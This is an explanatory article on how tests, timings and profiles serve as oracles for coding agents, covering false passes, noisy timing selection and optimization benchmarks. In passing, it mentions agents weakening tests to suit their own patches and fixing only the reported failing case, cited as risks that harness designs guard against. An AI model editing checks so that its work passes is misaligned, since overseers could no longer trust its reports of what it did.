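# Oracles in coding-agent loops: how tests, timings and profiles decide whether agents can improve code

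## What a coding agent's loop is and what an oracle tells it

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, edits code and runs commands to reach a goal, such as fixing a reported bug or making a program faster. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI. A chatbot can also write code, but an agent can run a check after an edit, read the result and edit again. The check might be a test suite, a timing measurement or a proof checker. Software testers call any such check an oracle. It indicates whether, or how well, a program does what people want, though it may be wrong.

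Much practical advice about agents comes down to giving them a good oracle. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of Claude Code, calls a check that the agent can run "the difference between a session you watch and one you walk away from". How much difference a check makes depends on the information it gives the agent and on how much the agent could have worked out by reading the code.

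### The loop

Most coding agents share one control structure, and it is short enough to write out:

```
history = [the user's request]

repeat at most N times:
    action = model(instructions, history)    # model picks the next step
    if action is "finish":                   # model decides to stop
        return the edited code
    result = run(action)                     # harness reads, edits or runs
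    append action and result to history      # harness records the result

report that the budget ran out               # harness forces a stop
```

To fix a small bug, an agent might read the file mentioned in the bug report, edit a line, run the tests, see two failures, edit again, rerun the tests and finish. The model chooses each step by outputting text that names an action. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, then opens the file or runs the tests and adds the output to the history. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes the model as supplying judgement (it breaks down the goal, selects actions, interprets feedback and decides when to revise) and the harness as turning those decisions into bounded changes that people can observe and revise.

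*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a minimal agent called Ark to show this structure. Ark's loop takes 18 lines of Python, fewer than the 33 lines of instructions that it sends to the model with every call. The model can choose from five actions: list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so Ark rebuilds the model's view of the work each time from only the four most recent steps and a short summary. An oracle can help only to the extent that the harness passes its output to the model. Ark's summary records whether the tests have run but not their output, so a failure message from six steps back no longer reaches the model.

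A loop's stop rule is the condition that ends it, and in most agents that condition is the model's own judgement that it has finished. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that seven of them use a plain loop of this kind as their main structure. Each runs until the model signals completion or the budget runs out. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the same convention in Claude Code and Codex. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a Codex turn always ends with a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The loop above does not check whether such a message is true.

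A harness can also control more of the loop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists deciding when validation runs and when execution may stop among a harness's jobs. In Aider, one of the agents in Rombaut's study, the user picks the files, the model only writes edits, and the harness runs a style checker and the tests after each edit. If either fails, Aider sends the error output back to the model, up to a fixed number of times. By contrast, in a project that had agents write a compiler, the harness started a new session whenever the previous one ended.

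The oracle's position in the loop also varies more than the standard picture suggests. In six of the ten tasks on which Valente ran Ark, the model listed files, read files and chose to finish before its patch (the set of changes that the agent submits) was applied and the tests ran. The sample is small, with one run per task, but it shows that an agent can have a test suite and still write its whole patch without any feedback from the tests.

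### The test oracle problem

A computer can generate a million inputs and run a program on all of them within minutes, but knowing what the program should have produced is harder. For example, anyone can run a program that plans the shortest delivery route through 200 towns. The route will look reasonable, but the person reading it usually has no independent way to know whether a shorter one exists.

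William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. By 1981 he was defining it as an external mechanism for checking test output. In a passage that the tester Michael Bolton quotes on DevelopSense, he listed its forms as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal design descriptions. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker published a paper on "non-testable" programs, those for which nobody has a practical way to tell right output from wrong. In the standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues define the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling, for a given input, the desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. They observe that nearly four decades of research had produced many advances in generating test inputs automatically, but none that settled how to check the outputs.

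Their formal definition is useful because it separates the ways in which an oracle can fall short. Write *a* for a record of what a tester did to a program and what the tester then observed. An oracle *D* maps *a* to true or false. It is a partial function, which means that for some records it has no answer at all. Now imagine a perfect oracle *G*, the "ground truth", which has the right answer for every record. Then:

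- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*: whatever the oracle accepts really is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*: the oracle accepts everything that is correct.

An oracle is unsound if it accepts a wrong program (a false pass) and incomplete if it rejects a right one (a false fail). According to Barr and colleagues, test oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. After a false fail, an agent goes back to work on code that was fine, while after a false pass it can stop with the bug still in place. A false pass becomes more likely if the agent may try many times.

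Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that the survey counted, 317 concerned oracles that come from a formal specification and only 56 (8%) concerned what to do when no automatic oracle exists. Barr and colleagues say that most testers in industry are in that position, with neither formal specifications nor automated partial oracles. The survey's counts are approximate because they rest on keyword searches.

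### Kinds of oracle

The most familiar oracle is a test with an expected output. Someone writes down that sorting [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3], and the test compares the program's output with that list. Determining the expected output takes the most work, because a person or another program has to supply the answer for each new test.

*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes a common generalisation in which a reference program generates the expected results. To check a new sorting routine, for example, one can run it and the programming language's built-in sort on the same thousand random lists and compare the outputs. This is called differential testing, and it misses any mistake that the two programs share. The reference may be slow and simple. It may also be an older version of the same program, as regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change) assumes.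 An agent therefore has a reference when asked to make an existing program faster, namely the slow version, but not when asked to fix a bug, because the old version is wrong at exactly the point in question.

Without a reference, a tester can check a property that must always hold. The output of a sort must be in order, and it must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both conditions. If the tester checks only the order, a routine that always returns an empty list will pass. Weaker properties are useful too. Bolton notes that a tester can reject 4.2 as the cosine of 72 without knowing the true value, because a cosine never exceeds 1. The weakest property is that the program should not crash, which a tester can check for nearly every program without a written specification.

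Some properties relate the outputs of two runs. Suppose a program computes sines to a hundred digits and nobody has the correct digits for x = 1.234. Since sin(π − x) = sin x, a tester can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed this method, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. It also works outside arithmetic (adding a price filter to a hotel search should never produce more hotels), but a faulty program can easily pass by accident, as a sine program that returns zero for every input would in the test above.

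All of these oracles check a program only on the inputs that somebody tried. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, showed how small a share of the possible inputs that can be, using a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception: if a function has a small finite set of inputs, testing all of them can prove it correct. Few programs that people pay agents to edit have so small a set of inputs.

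Dijkstra concluded that one has to look inside the program and reason about its structure. He proved a short search loop correct by mathematical induction, but admitted that the "pomp and length" of the proof infuriated him. A proof checker is a program that takes over the tedious part. It reads a formal statement of what some code should do, together with a proof, and checks that each step follows. For a sorting routine, the statement could be the two conditions above, and an accepted proof covers every possible list. The remaining risk is that the statement is incomplete. If its writer left out the condition about keeping the same items, the checker will accept a correct proof about a useless program.

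A timing is a different kind of oracle. Howden already listed timing information among the outputs of a test, and Barr and colleagues count execution time, heat and power consumption among the things a tester can observe. But a time of 4.1 seconds can be judged only against a set limit or the time of another version. Bolton makes a similar objection to definitions of testing based on correctness, because the point of benchmarking is to compare systems. A timing also needs a correctness check, because a sorting routine that returned the list unchanged would be faster than one that sorted it.

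### Verdict, measurement and diagnosis

An oracle can give an agent a verdict on whether the program is correct, a measurement of whether one version is better than another, or a diagnosis of where the fault is or where the program spends its time. An invented example shows why the distinction matters.

Suppose a company has a routine that sorts customer records by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining record and moving it to the front. It takes 250 seconds to sort 100,000 records, and the company asks an agent to speed it up. The routine has fifty tests, which all pass before the agent starts and will still pass after any edit that does not break the sorting, including one that makes it slower. The agent can use the test results to reject edits that break the sorting, but not to choose between working versions.

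With a timing, the agent can rank its attempts. It simplifies the code that compares two records and the time drops to 230 seconds, so it keeps the change. It then rearranges how the records sit in memory and the time rises to 260 seconds, so it reverts the change. This progress is slow. The timing doesn't show what to try next, and an agent that only makes small edits could keep saving a few seconds at a time for a long while.

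A profile, which is a breakdown of where a program spends its running time, gives that hint. It might show that comparing records takes 98% of the original 250 seconds, with 4,999,950,000 calls. Perfect work on everything else could then save at most five seconds. The call count is more informative than the percentage. It equals the number of ways to pair up 100,000 records, so the routine is comparing every record with every other one. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts small pieces and then combines them, needs fewer than 1.7 million comparisons for the same list. If each comparison takes as long as before, the total is less than a tenth of a second.

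A capable model might not need the profile in this case, because it would recognise the slow method when reading a forty-line file. Reading is a much worse way to find a slow sort in a 200,000-line program, where the sort runs as part of a monthly report. So the value of a diagnosis depends on how much the model can find by reading the code, which will differ between tasks and models.

One run of an oracle often provides more than one kind of information. If the agent's merge sort loses duplicate values, a test fails, which is a verdict. The message "expected [1, 2, 2], got [1, 2]" is also a fairly good diagnosis. The number of passing tests can serve as a crude measurement, though it counts a trivial test the same as a vital one. Some harnesses construct a score because their search method requires one. Moatless Tools, another agent in Rombaut's study, explores many partial attempts as branches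 of a tree, scores them from −100 to +100 and uses the scores to choose which branch to extend. Pass or fail alone would not distinguish between attempts that all fail so far.

### Tests that the agent never sees

Researchers need their own oracle to judge whether an agent improved a program, and the agent should not be able to work towards it directly. A standard choice for bug fixing is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects such as Django and Sympy. Each task gives the agent the text of an issue, usually a user's bug report, and a snapshot of the repository from before the developers fixed the problem. The agent edits the code and submits a patch. The benchmark's software then applies the patch in a clean container and runs tests specific to that task, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues describe in *To Run or Not to Run* (2026). Some of these held-out tests fail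 on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check that the bug is gone. Others already passed on the old code and must still pass, so they check that the patch broke nothing. A task counts as resolved only if both groups pass, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks that an agent resolves. "Verified" means that human reviewers screened out tasks with vague issue texts or unfair tests.

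An agent on this benchmark is therefore graded by a different oracle from the one it can use while it works. It can run the project's existing tests and any it writes itself. The existing tests usually passed while the bug was there, so they are a poor guide to it. To get a test that fails now and passes after a correct fix, the agent has to write one from the issue text. If it misreads the issue, the mistake will go into both the patch and the test.

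Valente's ten small tasks show how the working oracle and the grading oracle can give different results. Ark solved eight. In the other two, its patch passed every visible test but failed the hidden ones. One task was to have a shop program reject invalid orders with a particular type of error. The patch handled the cases in the visible tests, but an order whose customer had no id field still produced the wrong error type. The other task was to rename a function. Ark changed the definition and the visible test but overlooked another module that still used the old name, so the hidden tests could not load. Both false passes happened because the visible tests did not cover the faulty code, and Ark did not game the tests in either case.

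### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The belief that oracles decide whether agents can improve code has a strong and a weak version, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other. The strong version is that an agent without a reliable oracle to check its edits will not, on the whole, make a program better. Anthropic's guide leans toward this version when it warns that without a check, "looks done" is the only signal available, which leaves the user to notice every mistake. The weak version is that, with the same model and task, a more accurate or more informative oracle leads to better final code.

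An agent that fixes a large share of bugs without running anything would refute the strong version. The weak version would still hold if the same agent fixed clearly more bugs once it could run tests. In both versions, the oracle must be outside the model. If a model that spots a mistake in its own patch counted as consulting an oracle, no agent would ever work without one, and nothing could refute the strong version. The word "better" in the weak version is also ambiguous. An oracle can be better because it gives fewer false passes, measures more finely or diagnoses more precisely, and an agent may gain a lot from one of these improvements and nothing from another.

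Ordinary benchmark scores don't reveal much about how much the oracle matters. Rombaut warns that published results for different agents usually involve different models as well, and that the model probably matters more than the harness. A fair test keeps the model and the harness fixed and changes only the oracle. Lin and colleagues did this by varying only how much code each agent could run. They criticise an earlier comparison for changing more than one thing at once. Agentless, which replaces the loop with a fixed sequence of steps, gets competitive results on SWE-bench, but it drops both the repeated turns and the repeated test runs, so its scores don't show which of the two an agent can do without.

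## What theory says a faulty oracle can and cannot do

The simplest way to use an oracle is to write a patch, run the tests, and start from scratch if they fail. Coding agents differ slightly because they read the failure message before their next edit. But we can analyse the simple version exactly, and it shows how false passes affect a loop that gets many tries.

### The ceiling on trying again

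Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *t* the chance that a right attempt passes the tests, and *f* the chance that a wrong one passes. An attempt is right and passes with probability *pt*. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. In every other case it fails and the loop goes round again. So of the work that the loop finally accepts, the share that is right is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

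The number of attempts does not appear. The loop keeps nothing from its failures, so a fifth attempt has the same chances as the first, and a patch that passes on the fifth attempt deserves exactly as much trust as one that passes straight away. With tests that never reject right code (*t* = 1), the formula gives:

| Chance an attempt is right (*p*) | Chance a wrong one passes (*f*) | Share of accepted work that is right | Average attempts until a pass |
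|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 16.8 |

The first two rows have equally good tests and differ only in how hard the task is for the agent. On the harder task, two thirds of the accepted work is wrong. Better tests fix this in the last row, but the agent needs more attempts.

Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by *t*/*f*. When *t* is 1 and *f* is 0.1, odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19, still worse than even. For most accepted work on a hard task to be right, *f* has to be smaller than roughly *p*. A test suite that is good enough for routine work can therefore accept mostly wrong attempts on the tasks where an agent most needs help.

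False fails do less harm than false passes. If *f* is zero, everything that passes is right, and a low *t* only means more attempts. When *f* is above zero, false fails also lower the share of passing code that is right, because they give wrong attempts more chances to pass first. In the first row of the table, lowering *t* from 1 to 0.5 reduces that share from 0.81 to 0.68.

A loop with a limited budget may also end with nothing that passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact chance of ending with right code after *N* attempts as the share above multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. In the middle row of the table, one attempt produces right code on 5% of tasks, wrong code that passes on 9.5% and nothing on the rest. Ten attempts produce right code on 27%, wrong code on 52% and nothing on 21%. Iyengar also proves that false passes lower the chance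 of ending with right code by at most *N* × *f*, so five attempts against tests with *f* = 0.01 lose at most five percentage points.

When an agent has very few attempts, false fails can be a bigger problem than false passes. Iyengar analysed patches for SWE-bench Verified that a language model had judged without running them. With one patch per task, submitting only those rated above 0.5 lowered the resolve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge had rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them.

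### Resampling on real benchmarks

The ceiling became a practical question in 2024, when it looked as if a cheap model might match an expensive one by making more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let an open model make up to 250 separate attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of GitHub issues whose fixes touch a single file. One attempt solved 15.9% of the issues. With 250, at least one attempt succeeded on 56%, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But success was judged by held-out tests, which an agent at work never sees. On 11.3% of the issues, those tests could also give different verdicts on the same patch from one run to the next.

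Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used one oracle to select solutions and another to grade them. The first was the original test suite of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The second was HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same functions, and they treated its results as ground truth. For each model they collected at least 200 attempts per function, kept those that passed the original tests and ran the larger suite on them. In one false pass, a function that should return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

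The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing attempts that were wrong. For some models, passing attempts were right less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would let them match GPT-4o's accuracy. Functions with poor tests accounted for much of the effect.

Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for mistakes. A right answer earned one point, no answer earned nothing, and a false pass lost between zero and eight points. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. For the Code Llama and Command models, however, false passes increased only slowly with the number of attempts, and the best number could be much higher. The researchers could not explain this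 difference.

Passes on later attempts are less likely to be right, even though each attempt at a given task has the same chances as the first, because tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with numbers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They count 58% of tasks as easy (*p* = 0.87) and 42% as hard (*p* = 0.13), with *f* = 0.25 and *t* = 1 for both. By the formula, accepted work is right 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. Easy tasks supply most of the passes on the first attempt, so 84% of those passes are right. The easy tasks then drop out, and later passes come mainly from hard ones. If the loop runs until every task has a pass, only 72% of the accepted work is right.

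An estimate from the average *p* misses this decline, and it is always too high when *f* is the same for every task. In the example, the average *p* is 0.56, for which the formula gives 84%. That is the figure for the first attempt, not for the whole run. Varying difficulty also limits how often extra attempts produce a right answer. Llama-3-8B solves problems from one mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of solving each one within ten tries. The actual figure is 61%, Iyengar reports, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

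Iyengar's analysis confirms the ceiling and shows that the finding about weaker models doesn't mean they have a higher *f*. Across 17 models on HumanEval, *f* rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Presumably a strong model's mistakes are nearly right and pass a thin test suite, while a weak model's mistakes fail at once. The strong model's accepted work is still more often correct, because it makes far fewer mistakes. If the strong model is right 87% of the time and the weak model 10% (invented figures), the formula gives 96% and 88% as the shares of their accepted work that are correct. So *f* depends on both the test suite and the model, and a suite that worked well with last year's model may pass a much larger share of a newer model's wrong solutions.

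### The fastest of many noisy timings

Timings can mislead a loop even when every version of the program is correct. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions that all average ten seconds, and times each once on a machine where repeated runs vary by 2% (one standard deviation). On average, the fastest measured time will be 9.63 seconds, an apparent gain of 3.7% that is due entirely to noise.

The 3.7% figure comes from the normal distribution, where the largest of 20 random draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16, so the false gain is sizeable even with a few versions. Real timings are not quite normally distributed, because interruptions slow a run more than luck speeds one up, so the figure is only a guide.

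If the versions differ in true speed, part of the winner's measured lead is real. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share is *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is the spread of the true speeds and *e* is the noise. With both at 2%, the best of 20 versions leads the average by 5.3%, and half of that lead is real. With a true spread of 6% and the same noise, it leads by 11.8%, and nine tenths of that is real. Noise becomes a problem when an agent is looking for the last few percent, but an agent can ignore it when replacing a slow sorting method cuts the running time from four minutes to a fraction of a second.

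*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between overstating a gain and making a bad choice in randomised experiments. Among 20 equally fast versions there is no wrong choice, but the loop carries the overstated gain forward. If it times the current version afresh in every round and compounds the gains, ten such rounds would report a saving of 31% on a program that never got faster. If it keeps the lucky 9.63 seconds as the time to beat, a later version that truly takes 9.8 seconds will usually appear slower, and the loop will reject a real improvement.

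Hu and Tang measured the overstatement on prompts rather than code. Small Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions each round and kept the one that scored best on a fixed set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

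Averaging 25 runs of each version reduces the variation from 2% to 0.4%. This cuts the false gain of the best of 20 versions from 3.7% to about 0.75%, but it takes 500 runs instead of 20. It takes fewer runs to time only the winning version and the original again and report the new difference. That difference is right on average because it excludes the luck in the old runs, but a single new measurement can still be well off. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and the current instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias and left a typical error of about six points.

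A harness can also ignore every gain below a minimum threshold. Suppose it tests 20 versions that are all as fast as the original, with 2% noise in their timings, and the original's time is known exactly. The threshold has to be about 5.6% to keep the chance of accepting any of them at 5%. But it would also reject nearly all of a series of twenty real 1% gains, which together would save 18%. Hu and Tang found the same trade-off: none of their stricter acceptance rules beat "keep it if it scores better" over whole runs, and a conventional significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on one task. It is probably better to reduce the noise before setting the threshold. With 25 runs per version, a threshold of 1.1% is enough.

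*AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) builds several of these precautions into a harness for agents that tune GPU code and the servers that run language models. The harness times each piece of GPU code 100 times after 25 warm-up runs, and its protocol caps the variation between runs at 5%. When Chen remeasured 53 versions, the median deviation was 0.6%.

Repeating a measurement makes it more precise but does not fix a bad comparison. Chen's best version of one GPU routine was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the baseline the search had set out to improve. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's average speed-up on GPU routines fell from 1.43 to 0.88 (a slowdown) after the evaluation switched to a faster baseline and added hidden tests.

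### One misreading in both the patch and the test

The formula for false passes treats *f* as a fixed number, but in practice an agent often writes both the patch and the test. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this goes wrong when a bug occurs only if a function receives an empty list. The agent overlooks that condition, so it fixes only the ordinary case and writes a test with an ordinary list. The test passes even though the bug remains.

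Such a pass is good evidence that the code does what the agent meant, because the tests will catch slips such as a wrong index. It is hardly any evidence that the agent meant the right thing. *f* may be small for slips, but it is close to 1 for misreadings.

Ghanem (2026) puts the argument into a formula in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The chance that a flaw gets past the check equals the writer's error rate times the checker's miss rate, plus the covariance of the two. The covariance is positive when the writer and checker tend to fail on the same tasks.

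A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one issue in five is ambiguous. On those issues, the agent's patch is wrong 80% of the time, and its test would miss the flaw 90% of the time. On the clear issues, the figures are 5% and 2.5%. Both rates average 20% over all issues. A wrong patch passes the agent's test on 14.5% of issues, compared with the 4% predicted by multiplying the two averages. In the earlier formula, this raises *f* from 0.2 to 0.73 and lowers the share of accepted work that is right from 95% to 85%.

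Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often a checker misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. The ratio is 1 if the writer and checker fail independently, and 3.6 in the invented case.

In the 1980s Eckhardt and Lee argued that programs written by separate teams would fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs that people wrote independently to one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Miller showed that if the teams have to use different methods, their programs can in principle fail together less often than programs that fail independently.

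Having a second agent write the test therefore gives the test and the patch separate authors, but does not make them statistically independent. Tao and colleagues divide the work this way and are careful to make that distinction. Their test writer never sees the patch, and their repair agent cannot edit the test, so it cannot weaken the test to suit its patch. Both agents can still misread the issue in the same way, especially if they are copies of one model. Test quality also mattered, since feedback from a weak test writer left the repair agent worse off than having no tests, while feedback from a stronger one helped it.

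He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, deliberately produced a shared misreading by adding one false sentence to each task description, for instance that a list is sorted. They left the held-out tests unchanged. A model then wrote 64 programs per task and the tests used to choose among them. The false sentence reduced the share of generated tests that contradicted it by 10 to 19 percentage points. The chosen program was correct less often in every combination of model and benchmark, and a wrong program was chosen more often when a correct one was among the 64.

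Adding more tests from the same source raised a small Qwen model's share of right choices on HumanEval+ by only one point, while methods that relied less on the original tests raised it by four to five points. One of these methods checked each program's robustness separately, without assuming the false sentence was true. The models are small or old, and few real issues contain a planted falsehood, but the comparison isolates the mechanism well because only the false sentence changed.

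Using several judges has the same weakness. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. On those problems, taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one made practically no difference. It helped by as much as 4.8 points on a set of science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

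Adding a different kind of oracle will probably help more than adding another of the same kind. The old version of a program, an example output from the user and a crash on random input do not depend on how the agent interpreted the issue. A proof checker is independent in this way only if someone other than the agent wrote the statement to prove.

### Attempts that learn from failures

The ceiling assumes independent attempts, with the same *p* and *f* each time. Brown and colleagues kept their attempts completely separate and left learning from earlier attempts to future work. A coding agent does learn from its earlier attempts, and an error message from one can change both *p* and *f* for the next.

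In the middle row of the table, *p* is 0.05, *f* is 0.1 and a blind loop gets 34% of its accepted work right. If the first failure message shows the agent where the fault is and raises *p* to 0.5 for every later attempt, that share rises to 83% with the same leaky tests. Tao and colleagues give a real example of such a message from the Django web framework. The agent's first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument was non-empty, so an empty list skipped the check. A test using an empty list failed, and the agent changed the condition and passed on the next try.

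A message can also raise *f*. The agent can see from it which case the test checks, and may then repair only that case. The agent need not be cheating, since it is natural to fix only the failure that was reported. If *p* stays at 0.05 while *f* rises to 0.6 after the first failure, only 12% of the accepted work is right, much less than with blind draws.

So the formula still holds for each attempt, given what the agent knows by then, but the number of attempts now matters and can help or hurt. Feedback does not remove the problem of shared misreadings, because the agent gets a message only when a test fails, and a mistake that the tests miss causes no failure.

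An agent can also overrule its oracle. In Tao and colleagues' set-up, it may submit a patch that fails the test if it thinks the test is wrong, so a false fail need not make it discard a correct patch. It can also read the code before it runs anything, which may make *p* high from the start. With *p* = 0.9, a perfect oracle could raise the share of accepted work that is right by at most ten percentage points, and even a poor one with *f* = 0.5 would raise it to 95%. With *p* = 0.05, the same poor oracle would raise it to just under 10%. The algebra doesn't determine *p* for a given model and task, or how far a failure message raises it, so both have to be measured by experiment.

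## Experiments on making code faster with timings, tests and profiles

Making working code faster is the easiest task on which to measure how much feedback improves an agent's next attempt, because the old version serves as a reference and progress can be timed. Reading the code is often a poor way to judge its speed, because the time a line takes depends on how often it runs, on the data and on code several layers below it.

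### The task and its score

GSO (Global Software Optimization) is a benchmark of 102 code-optimization tasks from ten open-source projects, including the Python libraries NumPy (numerical arrays), pandas (tables) and Pillow (images). Shetty, Jain and colleagues searched the projects' histories for changes in which a developer had made something faster. For each task, the agent gets the code from just before such a change and a script that runs slowly on it. The agent must make the script run faster without changing what the project's code does. Held-out tests then use the same function in other ways, and the benchmark checks their results and running times.

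The standard prompt for the GSO benchmark, reproduced in Epoch AI's description of it, *GSO*, includes an instruction to write a timing script before editing anything and rerun it afterwards. So even the baseline agents in the experiments below have timings of their work, as long as they follow the instruction.

In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) built a larger set of 498 tasks from nine Python projects. They wrote the slow script for each task by hand and checked correctness with the project's own tests, which the agent has to find. SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 of these tasks, has no held-out workloads, so the script that the agent receives also decides its speed score. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers' median patch changed 20 lines on SWE-fficiency-Lite, compared with 140 on GSO. The developers also edited code in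 a compiled language such as C on 12% of SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks, compared with 59% of GSO tasks.

Both benchmarks compare the agent with that developer, called the expert. A speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one, and the speed-up ratio is the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's. If the expert makes a script 5 times as fast and the agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, the ratio is 1.2/5 = 0.24. The old running time cancels out, so the ratio is also the running time of the expert's code divided by that of the agent's code.

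On GSO's leaderboard, Opt@1 is the share of tasks on which a single attempt passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. The agent's version can therefore take up to about 5% longer to run than the expert's. Opt@1 gives no partial credit, so an agent that cuts a running time from 100 seconds to 11 fails the task if the expert cut it to 10.

SWE-fficiency's own score is the harmonic mean of the ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio. This gives heavy weight to the worst results. A task with the lowest allowed ratio, 0.001, adds 1,000 to the sum, while a task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1. An agent that matched the expert on 497 of 498 tasks and got the lowest ratio on the other would score 498/1,497, or 0.33.

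### Recent scores and what they measure

Scores on GSO have risen quickly. Shetty and colleagues found in 2025 that no model reached 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, according to GSO's update at the end of that year. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, which tabulates results from the benchmark's official reports, listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2% in July 2026. On SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues' best result was 0.225, for Claude Opus 4.5. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* listed MiniMax M3 at 0.348 as of June 2026. Both lists lack newer models, which probably score higher.

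The average score on SWE-fficiency is a harmonic mean, so a few very bad results can pull it far down. Ma and colleagues report that agents achieve less than 0.23 times the expert's speed-up on average, but their breakdown shows that Claude Opus 4.5 beat the expert on 43% of tasks. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the median ratio of that model's speed-up to the expert's at 0.986. They found that the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the scores of eight models, and that a single task carried a third of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's score. The harmonic mean is useful for penalising very bad results, but it is a poor guide to performance on a typical task, so Deng and colleagues report Opt@1 on both benchmarks.

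Agents that fall short often do so because they edit the wrong part of the code. Ma and colleagues divided each expert's gain among the functions that produced it and found that more than 68% came from functions the model never touched. In one pandas task, the expert avoided a slow conversion and made the script 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet submitted a shortcut for data with no missing values, which made the script 2.3 times as fast. Agents also tended to stop after the first measurable gain. When they did worse than the expert, they had typically used 30 to 50 of the 100 actions available.

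### A loop that measures and refuses to stop

Deng and colleagues wrote a harness, PerfAgent, to deal with both problems. It wraps an existing agent, Mini-SWE-Agent, and adds feedback before the agent starts and each time it submits a patch. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

Before the agent starts, the harness runs the slow script repeatedly for ten seconds with a sampling profiler called py-spy. A sampling profiler interrupts the program at regular intervals, here 100 times a second, and records which function is running and which functions called it. If a function appears in 80% of the samples, the program spends about 80% of its time there. Python's built-in profiler, cProfile, records every call, which slows the program down. It also cannot record what happens inside compiled code, so a slow routine written in C looks to the agent like a single slow line of Python.

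The raw samples would take up much of the model's limited context, so the harness condenses them. It drops the samples from loading and preparing data and groups the rest by function. For each function, it records the location, the chain of calls that led there, and the share of time spent in it, both including and excluding the functions it calls. Comparing the two shares shows whether the function itself is slow or calls something slow. The harness also marks code from outside the project, which the agent should not change. A separate call to a language model turns all this into a short written summary.

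The agent then works as usual until it submits a patch. An ordinary loop would end here, but PerfAgent's harness intercepts the submission, applies the patch, rebuilds the project and runs the tests. Running every test would be slow, since the pandas tasks in SWE-fficiency-Lite have about 165,000 usable tests each. The harness therefore uses a tool that tracks which tests execute which lines, and runs only the tests that the patch could affect, about 32,000 on average for pandas. The tool tracks only Python lines, so the harness can miss a fault in compiled code until the benchmark's final grading.

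If the build or a test fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again. If everything passes, the harness profiles the new version and returns the measured speed-up with a new profile summary, and the agent must keep optimising. The loop ends after five submissions or once the agent has spent five dollars. The harness then hands in the fastest version that passed, which may not be the last one. Choosing the fastest of several timings slightly overstates the gain, as theory predicts, but the benchmark times the chosen version again.

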